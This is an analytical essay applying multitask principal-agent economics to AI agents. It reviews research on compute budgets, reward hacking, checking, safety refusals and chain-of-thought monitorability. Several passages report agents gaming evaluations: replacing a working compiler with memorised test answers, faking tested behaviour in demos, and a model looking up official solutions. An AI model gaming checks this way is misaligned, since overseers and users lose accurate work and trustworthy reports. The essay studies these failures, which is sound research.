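# What takes the place of effort cost in multitask models when the agent is an AI

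## Why effort cost matters in the multitask model, and what an AI lacks

In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party (the principal), such as an employer, relies on another (the agent), such as an employee, to act on its behalf and cannot fully observe what the agent does. In the multitask version, the work has several parts, some easy to measure and others hard. Its best-known result is that if the employer pays for the part it can measure, the part it cannot measure may get worse. Researchers in AI safety often cite this result because developers train AI systems on scores and rewards that capture only some of what people want. However, the economic argument depends on human workers finding work burdensome, and on effort on one task making effort on another more burdensome. Software does not get tired, so if the result holds for an AI system, something other than fatigue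 must cause it.

### The teacher with two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, introduced the problem through a then-current dispute over whether schools should pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected such pay to make teachers work harder. Critics expected teachers to drill the basic skills tested on standardized exams and sacrifice curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing well. Earlier incentive models could not express the critics' worry because the agent had only one task, and the only question was how much of it the agent would do.

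In the two-task model, a teacher puts effort t₁ into basic skills and effort t₂ into higher-order thinking. The school's benefit is B(t₁, t₂). The teacher's cost, C(t₁, t₂), is the monetary equivalent of everything unpleasant about the work, minus whatever the teacher enjoys in it. The school sees a test score equal to t₁ plus random noise with variance σ², but nothing that depends on t₂. It pays a fixed salary plus a bonus of α for each point of the score. The teacher's risk aversion is r, so a bonus that depends on a noisy score is worth less to the teacher than its average amount. The score is a proxy, an objective that reflects only part of what the school wants. Higher-order thinking is an omitted attribute, something the school cares about that the proxy leaves out.

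The teacher raises each kind of effort until one more unit costs as much as it pays. This means C₁ = α for basic skills and C₂ = 0 for thinking skills, which earn no bonus. (A subscript marks a derivative, so C₁ is the cost of one more unit of t₁.) The critics' case then depends on the cross-partial C₁₂, the amount by which an extra unit of effort on basic skills raises the marginal cost of effort on thinking skills. If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks are substitutes in the teacher's cost, as when a morning of drill leaves less energy for discussion. This property is called effort-cost substitutability. If C₁₂ is negative, the tasks are complements, and practice at one makes the other easier.

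Suppose the bonus draws out one more unit of t₁ and C₁₂ is positive. The marginal cost of t₂ has now gone up by C₁₂. The teacher, who earns nothing for t₂, cuts it until its marginal cost is back at zero, and this takes a cut of C₁₂/C₂₂, where C₂₂ is the rate at which the marginal cost of t₂ rises with t₂ itself. The school has gained B₁ in basic skills and lost B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂ in thinking skills. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus puts that net gain on top and a discount for risk underneath:

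α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

With a noiseless test, or a teacher indifferent to risk, the denominator is 1 and the best bonus depends only on the net gain. Otherwise the best bonus also depends on C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂, which is how much the school must raise the bonus rate to get one more unit of t₁, after the teacher has readjusted t₂. The less a teacher responds to pay, the more risk the school must put on the teacher for each unit gained, and the smaller the best bonus.

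The numerator can also be negative. If thinking skills are valuable enough and C₁₂ is large enough, the school would do best to charge the teacher for high scores. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an agent who can lower measured performance at no cost would do so to avoid the charge, so the best practical bonus is zero, even if the measure is perfectly accurate.

Numbers help here. Let B = t₁ + t₂, let the test be free of noise, and let

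C = ½(t₁² + t₂²) + γ·t₁·t₂ − 2(t₁ + t₂).

The cross-partial is then γ. The last term makes the first stretch of work pleasant, so the teacher does some of each task without a bonus. The formula reduces to a best bonus of 1 − γ. The surplus in the table is B − C, the school's benefit minus the teacher's cost. The salary cancels out because the school pays what the teacher receives.

| Bonus α | Efforts (t₁, t₂) at γ = 0.5 | Surplus | Efforts (t₁, t₂) at γ = 0 | Surplus |
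|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.33, 1.33) | 5.33 | (2, 2) | 8 |
| 0.5 | (2, 1) | 5.5 | (2.5, 2) | 8.38 |
| 1 | (2.67, 0.67) | 5.33 | (3, 2) | 8.5 |

At γ = 0.5, the full bonus halves the teaching of thinking skills and produces the same total surplus as no bonus, 5.33. The best available bonus is half-strength, but it closes only a quarter of the gap between 5.33 and 6, the surplus if the school could dictate both efforts and chose (2, 2). At γ = 0, t₂ stays at 2 whatever the school pays for test scores, so the school has no reason to weaken the bonus.

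Holmstrom (2018), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, the published version of his Nobel lecture, explains that an employer can encourage a hard-to-measure task by paying for some poor measure of it, or by paying less for the measured task that competes with it. When the bonus for the measured task already draws out the ideal amount of work, lowering it slightly loses almost nothing on that task, because the last unit of effort was worth only about what it cost the worker.

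The rule of 1 − γ applies only while both tasks receive some effort. In this example, once γ exceeds 0.8, the school does better to give up on thinking skills, pay the full bonus of 1 and collect a surplus of 4.5. This is because B = t₁ + t₂ treats a unit of one task as a perfect substitute for a unit of the other. Strong competition between tasks in the agent's cost therefore does not justify weak incentives unless the principal also cannot do without the omitted attribute.

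### Why a fixed wage can be best

Holmstrom and Milgrom's most striking result combines those two conditions. They first suppose that the tasks are perfect substitutes in the agent's cost, so that C depends only on the total t₁ + t₂. The agent then has a single stock of time or attention and puts all of it into whichever task pays more. To get work on both tasks, the principal has to pay the same rate for each. If the principal cannot measure one task, it cannot pay for that task, so the rate for both has to be zero.

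Their Proposition 1 applies this to home remodeling. A homeowner can tell whether the contractor finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. The job is worth nothing if the contractor neglects these entirely. Under these assumptions, the best linear contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

The proof compares three contracts. With a fixed sum and no bonus, the contractor works until further work would start to be a burden, and divides the time as the homeowner asks. With any positive bonus, the contractor spends all the time on finishing early and none on the unmeasured side, so the job is worth nothing. With a negative bonus, the contractor ignores the deadline and works less in total, so the homeowner again does worse than with the fixed sum. The comparison does not involve risk, so the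 result holds even when r is zero.

The drop is abrupt. Take the cost function above with γ = 1 and let the value of the job be the product of the two efforts. Under a fixed wage, the contractor works 2 units in total, one on each task, and the surplus is 3. The surplus exceeds the value of the job, which is 1, because the contractor enjoys the work. With a bonus of one cent for punctuality, the contractor puts all the effort there, and the surplus falls to about 2. With a bonus of 1, it falls to 1.5.

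This argument depends on two assumptions. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a worker "may take pleasure in working up to some limit" and needs incentives only beyond it. They also assume that, within that limit, the agent doesn't care how the time is divided and is willing to follow the principal's preference. Without the first assumption, a fixed wage would buy no work, and without the second, the contractor might spend the voluntary hours on whatever part of the job is most fun. Models with one task usually assume that an agent without incentives does nothing. That assumption is harmless with one task, but Holmstrom and Milgrom note that it can matter a great deal with several.

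If the term −2(t₁ + t₂) is deleted from the teacher's cost, even the first minute of work is a burden. At γ = 0.5, the teacher then puts nothing into thinking skills at any bonus, including zero, and the best bonus rises from 0.5 to 1. A low bonus was useful only because it protected the thinking skills that the teacher was willing to teach anyway. In this sense, the advice to keep incentives weak applies to agents with some goodwill.

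For human workers, the theory fits several observed patterns. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fast-food chains, where franchisees keep at least 90 percent of sales while managers of similar company-owned stores typically receive no explicit incentive pay. They also cite research on electronics firms, which tend to employ their own sales staff rather than use independent representatives when an individual's sales are hard to measure. These patterns don't establish that the theory's mechanism is the cause. For remodeling contracts, Holmstrom and Milgrom themselves offer a rival explanation: homeowners often change the design midway, which would void a clause about timely completion.

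### The three jobs of effort cost

One function, C, does three different jobs in this model, and because one function does them all they are easy to run together.

Effort cost limits total work because the marginal cost rises as the teacher does more, until more work is no longer worthwhile. If it did not rise, a bonus large enough to start the teacher working would lead the teacher to teach to the test without limit.

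Effort cost also couples the tasks, through its cross-partial. When the cross-partial is zero, as in the γ = 0 columns of the table, a teacher can still have a firm limit on each activity, but a bonus for one does not affect the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of job design uses this point. If a school can give basic skills to one teacher and thinking skills to another, each teacher still tires, but drilling no longer uses up the energy that discussion needs. More generally, they find that an employer should group the easily measured tasks in one worker's job and the rest in another's.

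Finally, effort cost provides a scale for judging how strong a bonus is. A bonus of α = 0.5 is moderate only because the teacher weighs it against C. If the teacher maximized only α·t₁, they would do the same thing whether α was 0.5 or 500. Incentive strength is how strongly the agent's objective responds to measured performance relative to everything else in that objective, so it has no meaning when the objective contains nothing else.

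A limit on an agent's work can do some of the three jobs of effort cost without doing all of them. For example, a teacher might never tire, care only about the bonus and have a school day of exactly eight hours. The day limits total work and couples the tasks, since an hour of drill is an hour without discussion. But any positive bonus, however small, leads the teacher to spend all eight hours on drill, so halving the bonus changes nothing. The lesson about moderate incentives relies partly on effort varying with the size of the bonus, and that premise fails for an agent of this type.

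The example also separates two kinds of harm to an omitted attribute that people often describe in the same words. *Displacement* occurs when a stronger reward for a measured attribute lowers an omitted one because both draw on the same scarce resource. For the teacher at γ = 0.5, t₂ falls from 1.33 to 0.67 as the bonus rises from 0 to 1. *Neglect* occurs when an omitted attribute gets nothing because nothing rewards it, whether or not anything is scarce. For the teacher without goodwill, t₂ is zero at every bonus, and would still be zero if drilling took no energy away from discussion.

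Someone who looks only at a school with a large bonus and no teaching of thinking skills cannot tell displacement from neglect. To distinguish them, one has to change the bonus or the supply of the scarce resource and see whether the omitted attribute changes. The distinction matters because a weaker bonus or a longer school day can relieve displacement, but neither will help with neglect. Neglect requires adding the missing attribute to the objective or finding an agent who already cares about it.

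### An agent with no fatigue and no wage

In reinforcement learning, the developer specifies a reward function, which assigns a number to what the system does, and training adjusts the system until its behavior scores well. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare this function to an incomplete contract, one that fails to say what should happen in every circumstance, and regard the incompleteness as routine and largely unavoidable. They note that people arrive with their own utility functions, whereas the designer sets an AI system's goal. In their view, a conflict of interest still arises whenever the reward function departs from what people actually want.

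Their paper does discuss multitasking. They observe that an instruction to get coffee is really an instruction to get coffee and avoid harming the people in the break room. They take from Holmstrom and Milgrom the lesson that focusing only on the measurable task may degrade performance on the unmeasurable one. A developer of self-driving cars might therefore have to reward speed less than it could, so that a much less reliable reward for cooperative driving can have its full effect. In some cases the developer might leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward altogether. They mention the effort of human agents but don't identify anything that takes the place of effort cost in the car.

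Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's own examples suggest that what replaces effort cost varies. A car that lets others merge arrives later, so it must trade speed against courtesy even though it doesn't get tired. A smaller reward for speed can help here because the same objective also rewards cooperation. In another example, which they borrow from earlier work on AI accidents, a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room, and a vase stands in its path. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot neglects it and knocks it over. Halving the reward per box leaves the same path best, so the multitask advice to weaken incentives doesn't help. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield instead look for a solution in systems that could learn from a community's norms that breaking vases is wrong.

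More has been written about AI agents' lack of interest in pay than about their lack of fatigue. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that pay-for-performance cannot readily govern AI agents, because it relies on self-interest and an AI agent has, by default, no interest in money. A developer could perhaps build in such an interest, but that might create the conflicts that agency law exists to manage. Kolt adds that when AI agents cause harm, the cause is often a lack of competence rather than motivation. These are good reasons not to offer an AI agent financial incentives, but they apply less to the multitask model, in which α need not be money. A training reward can serve as the bonus, whereas the effort cost C has no obvious counterpart in an AI.

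The most direct examination of whether principal-agent results apply to AI is a post by Carlier and Davidson (2020), *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* The economist Robin Hanson had argued that some AI catastrophe scenarios amount to agency problems so large that the economic literature gives little reason to expect them. Carlier and Davidson reply that the literature provides little evidence for or against those scenarios. Its models rarely feature a principal less capable than the agent. After an extensive search that included asking contract theorists, they found only two papers that did. The models also typically assume that someone can enforce the contract, and they are brittle, in that small changes in assumptions overturn their conclusions. For example, the teacher's best bonus doubles when one term drops out of the cost function.

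Carlier and Davidson write that AI systems will probably work for people by default and not for pay, but that this should make little difference, since a modeler could replace the wage with another resource the AI cares about, such as computing power. That seems right for the wage, which is what the agent gains from the work. But the model also needs an effort cost, which is what the agent gives up to do the work, and replacing the wage with computing power doesn't provide one.

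Hanson objected in the comments that one could make the same charge of unproven and sensitive assumptions against any area of theory. The authors replied that they did not think agency theory useless, only that the existing models describe different situations and that new ones could be informative. For multitask incentives, the two sides disagree less than it seems, because both could accept that the model is sound on its own assumptions and that whether those assumptions describe a given AI system has to be checked. Hadfield and Koh (2025) take a similar position in *An Economy of AI Agents*. They resist the tempting conclusion that relabeling the existing economic models would be enough for AI agents, partly because evidence about how these systems behave is thin and quickly goes out of date.

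Some economists do include an effort cost in their models of AI agents. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) assume an agent that maximizes the user's payment minus the cost of carrying out the task, with compute as the main example of effort. They acknowledge that the assumption rests to some extent on "conflating AI agents with their providers". As preliminary evidence, they cite a decline in the performance of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on complex engineering tasks. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to two design changes: the model began to decide for itself how long to think, and the default effort level was set to medium. The episode shows that a company's computing bill can affect how its product behaves, but not that the product has an effort cost of its own. Providers also don't always benefit from using less compute. Immorlica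 and Talgam-Cohen note that a flat subscription can encourage a provider to settle for lower quality, while payment per token (the unit of text that language models process) can encourage wordiness.

An agent with a cost of this kind may also lack the goodwill on which the fixed-wage result depends. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) models an AI agent that receives a share of the value it produces and chooses how many tokens to spend on reasoning. Below a threshold share, it spends none. If an unmeasured and unpaid second task were added to such a model, the agent would spend no tokens on it at any share, so lowering the payment for the measured task would not stop the agent from neglecting the unmeasured one.

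Without the effort cost C, an AI system may or may not have something that limits its total work, something that links the attributes it supplies, and something in its objective that offsets the measured reward. One mechanism need not do all three. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, replace the effort cost with a finite computation budget. A training penalty for departing from earlier behavior can determine how strong the incentive is. The link between attributes may lie outside the agent's costs. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) likens the cost dependencies of multitask models to constraints that link the dimensions of a system's output. Goodwill also needs a counterpart, because a stronger reward can displace the omitted attribute only if the system would supply some of it with no reward for the measured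 one.

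## An AI agent that divides a fixed compute budget

A language model that reasons before answering does so by generating text, and each token takes computation. If a developer caps the total, tokens used to check a proof cannot also be used to explain it. Wang and Huang base their model of reward hacking (pursuing a high score in ways that defeat its purpose) on this kind of scarcity. Their agent has a limited amount of compute but no effort cost for using it.

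### How the agent divides its budget

Wang and Huang start from axioms that they think no alignment researcher would deny. An output has at least two attributes that people care about, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The agent responds to the evaluation, since otherwise training would not work. It also has finite resources, B, so e₁ + e₂ + … ≤ B, where eᵢ is the amount it allocates to attribute i. A fifth axiom concerns agents that use tools.

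The quality of an attribute, qᵢ = gᵢ(eᵢ), depends only on what the agent spends on that attribute. More spending always helps, but by less and less. People value the output at w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …, while the agent behaves as if it were maximizing the same sum with its own weights, vᵢ, in place of wᵢ:

- vᵢ = λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers attribute i
- vᵢ = (1 − λ)wᵢ if it does not

Here rᵢ is the weight that the evaluation puts on the attribute. Wang and Huang call λ, which lies strictly between 0 and 1, the alignment gap. It measures how far the evaluation, rather than people's actual values, drives the agent's behavior. They suggest estimating it by comparing the agent's behavior with and without evaluation. The term (1 − λ)wᵢ corresponds to the contractor's goodwill in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model and represents a motive that competes with the reward.

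The agent does best when the last unit of compute spent on each attribute adds the same amount to its objective, so that vᵢgᵢ′(eᵢ) = μ for every attribute that receives compute. Here μ is the budget's shadow price, the amount the objective would gain from one more unit of compute. It takes the place of the teacher's marginal effort cost, because the agent spends on each attribute until one more unit would add more elsewhere. When the reward for a measured attribute goes up, the agent moves compute to it, which leaves less for the other attributes and raises μ. An omitted attribute then keeps its share only if another unit spent on it would add more to the objective than before.

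For example, suppose people value an answer's accuracy and clarity equally (w₁ = w₂ = 1), but the evaluation scores only accuracy (r₁ = 1), and λ = 0.5. The agent's weights are then 1 for accuracy and 0.5 for clarity. If the quality of each is the square root of the compute spent on it, the agent spends in proportion to the squares of these weights, so it splits a budget of 100 into 80 for accuracy and 20 for clarity. People would prefer a 50/50 split, which gives a total quality of 14.1. The agent's split gives 13.4, only about 5 percent less, but it lowers clarity from 7.1 to 4.5.

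With a budget of 400, clarity gets 80 units, more than an ideal split of the smaller budget would give it. Clarity's share is still too small by the same proportion, but clarity is far from its worst value. It reaches that value only when λ = 1, a case that Wang and Huang exclude. The agent then puts no weight on clarity and neglects it, allocating no compute to it however large the budget.

Units of compute are perfect substitutes here, like the contractor's hours in the remodeling example. But the agent responds less strongly than the contractor because it values clarity in its own right and because each further unit spent on accuracy yields less, so at some point clarity becomes the better use.

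Wang and Huang's Proposition 1 generalizes the example. An omitted attribute never gets more compute than under the ideal division, it gets strictly less whenever the agent's division and the ideal one both give every attribute some compute, and the output is worth less to people as a result. The proof uses the ratio of the agent's weight to people's weight, vᵢ/wᵢ. This ratio is 1 − λ for an omitted attribute and 1 − λ + λrᵢ/wᵢ, which is always larger, for a measured one.

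The rest of the argument follows from a lemma about reallocation. When the weights change, the attribute with the lowest ratio of new weight to old cannot gain compute. If it did, diminishing returns would lower its marginal quality, which is possible only if the shadow price had fallen by a larger factor than the attribute's weight had. But every other attribute has a ratio at least as high, so each of them would gain compute too, which is impossible with a fixed budget.

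The paper's title describes reward hacking as an equilibrium, and the abstract describes it as structural. But the loss is strict only if the ideal division gives some compute to the omitted attribute, a condition missing from the proposition. If clarity mattered so little that people would want all 100 units to go to accuracy, the agent would also put all 100 there, and there would be no distortion.

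### A cap and a price per token

An agent's compute can also be limited without a cap, if its objective subtracts a constant penalty for each unit used. At a penalty of 0.05 per unit, the agent in the example spends 100 units on accuracy and 25 on clarity. A cap of 125 units would produce the same split, so nobody could tell from one allocation whether the agent faced a penalty or a cap.

They differ when the reward changes. Suppose the developer raises r₁ from 1 to 3, which doubles the agent's weight on accuracy from 1 to 2.

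| Limit on compute | Accuracy / clarity at weight 1 | Accuracy / clarity at weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 100 | 80 / 20 | 94 / 6 |
| Constant price of 0.05 | 100 / 25 | 400 / 25 |
| Price of 0.0004 times total use | 100 / 25 | 177 / 11 |

Under the cap, the stronger reward raises the shadow price from 0.056 to 0.103, and this displaces clarity, whose compute falls from 20 units to about 6. Under the constant price, clarity stays at 25 units because the price doesn't depend on how much compute accuracy uses. In the terms of the teacher's model, the cross-partial is zero. In the last row, the price rises with total use, so the cross-partial is positive and displacement partly returns.

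Under a constant price, the agent can still neglect clarity, partly or completely, because clarity isn't rewarded. An agent that gave clarity its full weight would spend 100 units on it, not 25, and an agent with λ = 1 would spend none. Raising the price to 0.10 would cut accuracy from 100 units to 25 and clarity from 25 to about 6. So a fall in an omitted attribute when tokens become scarcer doesn't by itself establish displacement. The attribute may fall only because it takes tokens to produce.

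Wang and Huang offer developers a distortion index, the ratio vᵢ/wᵢ for each attribute. Developers could compute it before deployment, since they can inspect a reward model and often differentiate it. Wang and Huang state that a measured attribute gets more than its ideal amount if its index is above 1 and less if it is below 1. This is correct under a constant price, where each attribute's compute depends only on its own weight, but it can fail under the cap that they assume. In the example, accuracy has an index of exactly 1 but gets 80 units instead of 50, because clarity's weight has fallen and the two share a budget. The index still correctly identifies the omitted attributes as the most exposed.

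Developers use both caps and per-token penalties. According to *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), the Qwen3 models enforce a cap by interrupting the reasoning when it reaches the thinking budget. Kimi K3's training penalizes a response for length only if it exceeds a token budget for the problem. Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling was trained with a constant penalty per token, and a system message specifies how much effort it should spend, as Raschka describes in *inkling architecture benchmark notes*.

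Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II*, train a model with a token cap and explain why this differs from a per-token penalty. They put three math problems into one response with a shared limit of 8,000 tokens and reward the fraction the model answers correctly. If extra reasoning raises the chance of solving one problem by 10 percentage points, the expected reward rises by 0.1/3, however many tokens the reasoning uses. If it also leaves no room for an answer that had a 60 percent chance of being right, the expected reward falls by 0.5/3 overall. A per-token penalty would count against the extra reasoning even when there was room for it.

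In Yang and colleagues' run with an 8-billion-parameter model, the average response shrank from 6,867 tokens to 5,034 while the accuracy reward rose from 0.142 to 0.509. Because the three problems shared a cap, a longer answer to one left less room for the others, and the model learned to use fewer tokens. But the reward covered all three problems, and Yang and colleagues tested only accuracy afterward, so the result doesn't show what happened to qualities the reward left out.

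*DUET* (2026) divides a token budget among training prompts by deciding how many sample answers each prompt gets. At each step it calculates a shadow price for tokens, which is the multiplier that makes total use match the budget. The multiplier rises as tokens become scarcer, which reduces the number of samples for every prompt.

The "effort" settings on commercial models are harder to classify. Sun and colleagues varied only this setting across eight models and four benchmarks, and found that it acts more like a fixed multiplier on computation than like an upper limit. On tasks that a model solved at every level, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. This resembles a change in the price of tokens more than a change in a cap. Limiting one kind of compute also doesn't necessarily limit the total. GPT-5.6-luna averaged 5.4 calls per task at low effort and 21.5 with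 reasoning switched off, which made it 4.58 times as expensive with reasoning off.

### When compute is left over

Wang and Huang assume that more compute always improves every attribute, so their agent always uses its whole budget. If measured quality can stop improving, the trade-off between attributes can disappear. Suppose accuracy in the example stops improving after 60 units, perhaps because the answer already passes every test. With a budget of 100, the agent spends 60 on accuracy and 40 on clarity, and doubling the reward for accuracy doesn't change this split. If clarity also stops improving, at 30 units, then 10 units go unused and the shadow price of compute is zero.

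An agent with λ = 1 also stops at 60 units for accuracy, leaving 40 units idle and using none on clarity. Spare compute ends displacement, but it helps an omitted attribute only if the agent's objective gives the agent a reason to use that compute on the attribute.

Real models do leave compute unused. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* represents a model's output as a curve that flattens as its token budget grows, and calibrates the curve on two benchmarks of math and general knowledge. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), researchers gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 competition math problems with stated budgets from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. It used about 8,000 tokens regardless of the budget. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3-8B on grade-school math. The model used 433 tokens when asked to keep to 256, and 735 when asked to keep to 1,024. Accuracy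 was the same at every budget. A model may therefore exceed a tight limit set in its prompt, and a loose one may have no effect.

Giving a programming agent more compute may not improve the attributes that its tests omit. In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth et al., 2026), agents wrote 30 substantial programs, from a parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see and run tests of individual features, while a hidden set tested whether those features worked in combination, as the written specification required. Every leading agent scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests were lower. Additional rounds of search did not reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse.

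In one run, an agent wrote a genuine C compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search kept whichever program scored highest on the visible tests, so it later replaced the compiler with a 2,900-line table of memorized answers that passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. A shortage of compute cannot explain this, since the search had already found the better program using less compute.

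To remedy neglect, Zhao and colleagues added the missing attribute to the objective by making tests of combined features visible. The gap between scores on visible and hidden tests fell from 35 percentage points to 9 for a database program, but it grew by 25 points for the C compiler and barely changed for several other programs. They suggest that some combinations were too hard for the agents. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes a related failure among programming agents that had access to the tests. The agents passed by writing the tested behavior into a throwaway demo, and left the library the user had asked for unused or missing.

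### What the model leaves out

In the model, an attribute's quality depends only on the compute spent on it, so each token can serve only one attribute. In practice, reasoning that makes an answer more accurate may also make it more coherent. Wang and Huang acknowledge that an omitted attribute can "free-ride" on a measured one in this way, which weakens their result but does not overturn it. Suppose a quarter of the compute spent on accuracy also counts toward clarity. The agent in the example then spends all 100 units on accuracy, but clarity still reaches 5.0, compared with 4.5 when the agent spent 20 units on it directly. The loss relative to the ideal division falls from about 5 percent to under 2 percent.

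Wang and Huang also argue that the problem gets worse as agents gain tools. Each tool adds an attribute (did the agent use it correctly?), and so does each pair of tools that interact (did the output of one suit the other?). With T tools there are at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 attributes, where α is the share of pairs that interact. If half of all pairs interact, 10 tools produce about 32 attributes and 100 tools produce about 2,575. An evaluation team that covers three attributes per tool would cover nearly all of them with 10 tools but 12 percent with 100. To keep up, evaluation spending would have to grow with the square of the number of tools, which Wang and Huang consider unsustainable. One objection is that a single overall score could cover everything at once. They reply that one number gives feedback on only one dimension. This reply is weak, since the agent in their own model maximizes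 a single weighted sum, and a score that weighted every attribute as people do would cause no distortion. The hard part is building a score that responds properly to every interaction. The paper does not test their prediction that the same model will do worse on unmeasured attributes when it has more tools.

Wang and Huang report no experiments but propose some that would vary the budget, the number of tools, and what the evaluation covers and rewards. To test directly for displacement, researchers could hold a token cap fixed, strengthen the reward for a measured quality, and check whether an unrewarded one falls. They could then lift the cap and check whether the effect goes away. The closest experiments from 2025 and 2026 vary the supply of tokens but not the strength of the reward. They can show whether an unrewarded quality needs tokens, which is a precondition for displacement, but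 not whether displacement occurs.

### Does checking fall when tokens are scarce?

Models seem to check their work more when they have more tokens to use. *L1* (2025) introduced models trained to meet a token target given in the prompt. Their 4,096-token outputs used words associated with self-correction and verification at about twice the normalized rate of their 512-token outputs.

Sun and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the lowest and highest effort settings of eight programming agents. They had a language model label each step the agents took on 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, Claude Sonnet 5 went from 6.6 checking steps at the lowest setting to 12.3 at the highest on tasks it passed at both, and from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs, all eight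 models checked more at the highest setting.

Checking is less clearly an omitted attribute, since a reward for correct answers also rewards any check that catches a mistake. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compared reasoning traces that followed the same plan at different lengths. In models trained to reason, length by itself made almost no difference to accuracy, but checking steps were more common in the successful traces. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) found that verification and revision dominated the reasoning of four models, but that over 90 percent of revisions left a right answer right or a wrong answer wrong. Some checks may therefore be valuable even though most change nothing. A training penalty on length would then favor dropping much of the checking, because the score for correct answers would barely fall. Neither experiment tested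 this inference.

More effort did not improve every unrewarded attribute. On SWE-Bench Pro, the project history sometimes contained the official solution, and GPT-5.6-sol looked it up on 15.9 percent of tasks at low effort and 75.0 percent at a higher setting. Sun and colleagues then removed the history and restricted internet access. At the higher setting, the model still tried to find answers online on 68.2 percent of tasks, and its success rate fell from 77.3 to 59.1 percent. If solving the problem without looking up the answer is an omitted attribute, it got worse with more compute.

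### Does safety fall when tokens are scarce?

The clearest evidence that safety can depend on tokens comes from requests whose harmful purpose the model has to infer. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested GPT-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on such requests. The model's safety score, averaged over contexts of different lengths, was 27.0 percent at low effort, 64.6 at medium and 80.4 at high. Without added context to search through, the scores were 72, 91 and 92 percent, so the extra tokens used at high effort barely improved safety over medium. The shadow price of an attribute can therefore be high on one request and close to zero on another.

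Two other experiments give similar evidence. *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (Balaji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters to follow token targets and tested them on 60 jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's safeguards. Safety improved as the target rose from 512 tokens to 3,600. However, the training reward included safety, so safety was not an omitted attribute. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) gave models moral dilemmas in which honesty had a downside, and found that reasoning before answering consistently made several families of models more honest.

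When a request is plainly harmful, extra reasoning seems to matter much less. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, gave four open-weight models 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones. They sampled 32 responses to each prompt with visible reasoning on and 32 with it off. The majority outcome, refusing or complying, was the same in both modes for 70 to 97 percent of prompts. With reasoning on, three models complied more and the fourth refused more, but none got better at both refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones. A simple classifier predicted the outcome from a model's internal state at the first reasoning token, with a balanced accuracy of 76 to 88 percent.

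Other results count against a general rule. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) trained models to classify harmful content and found that one sentence of reasoning worked about as well as longer reasoning. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used 285 prompts to test whether models put protecting a particular subject ahead of the consequences. More effort reduced this tendency in several models, but Claude Sonnet changed little and one GPT model got worse between its two highest effort settings.

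Training a model to reason more briefly changes the model itself as well as the number of tokens it uses, so the training could affect safety separately from token scarcity. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained this way with their originals on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. If scarcity harmed safety, the models that used the fewest tokens should have refused the fewest requests.

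| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Safe responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 682 | 68.8 |
| With length-controlled training (L1-Exact) | 553 | 58.8 |
| With TokenSkip, which removes tokens | 500 | 65.3 |
| With the instruction "Be concise." | 880 | 63.0 |
| With training on short, good answers | 648 | 65.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, original | 1,378 | 71.5 |
| With training on short, good answers | 376 | 82.2 |

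The methods that left the shortest reasoning did not consistently cause the largest loss of safety. TokenSkip used fewer tokens than length-controlled training, but safety fell by 3.5 percentage points instead of 10. Instructing the model to be concise lengthened its reasoning on these prompts, yet safety still fell. In the DeepSeek model, training on pairs of answers in which the shorter one was also better cut reasoning by 73 percent and made the model safer. The same training looks less impressive on Qwen3-8B, where safety fell by only 3.8 points but the reasoning on these prompts shrank by just 5 percent.

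Length-controlled training also raised Qwen3-8B's multilingual accuracy from 65.9 to 68.2 percent, and its rate of admitting that a question had no answer in the text from 75.8 to 79.0 percent. Both improved with fewer tokens, while safety declined. Zeng and colleagues conclude that shorter reasoning does not in itself cause the harm and that the method of shortening it matters. They conjecture that training may overwrite parameters that encode safe behavior, or that cutting the reasoning may remove the room a model needs to reconsider a harmful plan. Only the second explanation involves a shortage of tokens, and the table gives more support to the first.

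### Does reasoning become less clear?

People who monitor AI systems often read a system's reasoning text to find out why it acted as it did. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that training a model to keep this text short, or to write it in a certain style, might make it a less faithful record of how the model reached its decision. None of the experiments above tested this prediction by measuring clarity or faithfulness at different token limits.

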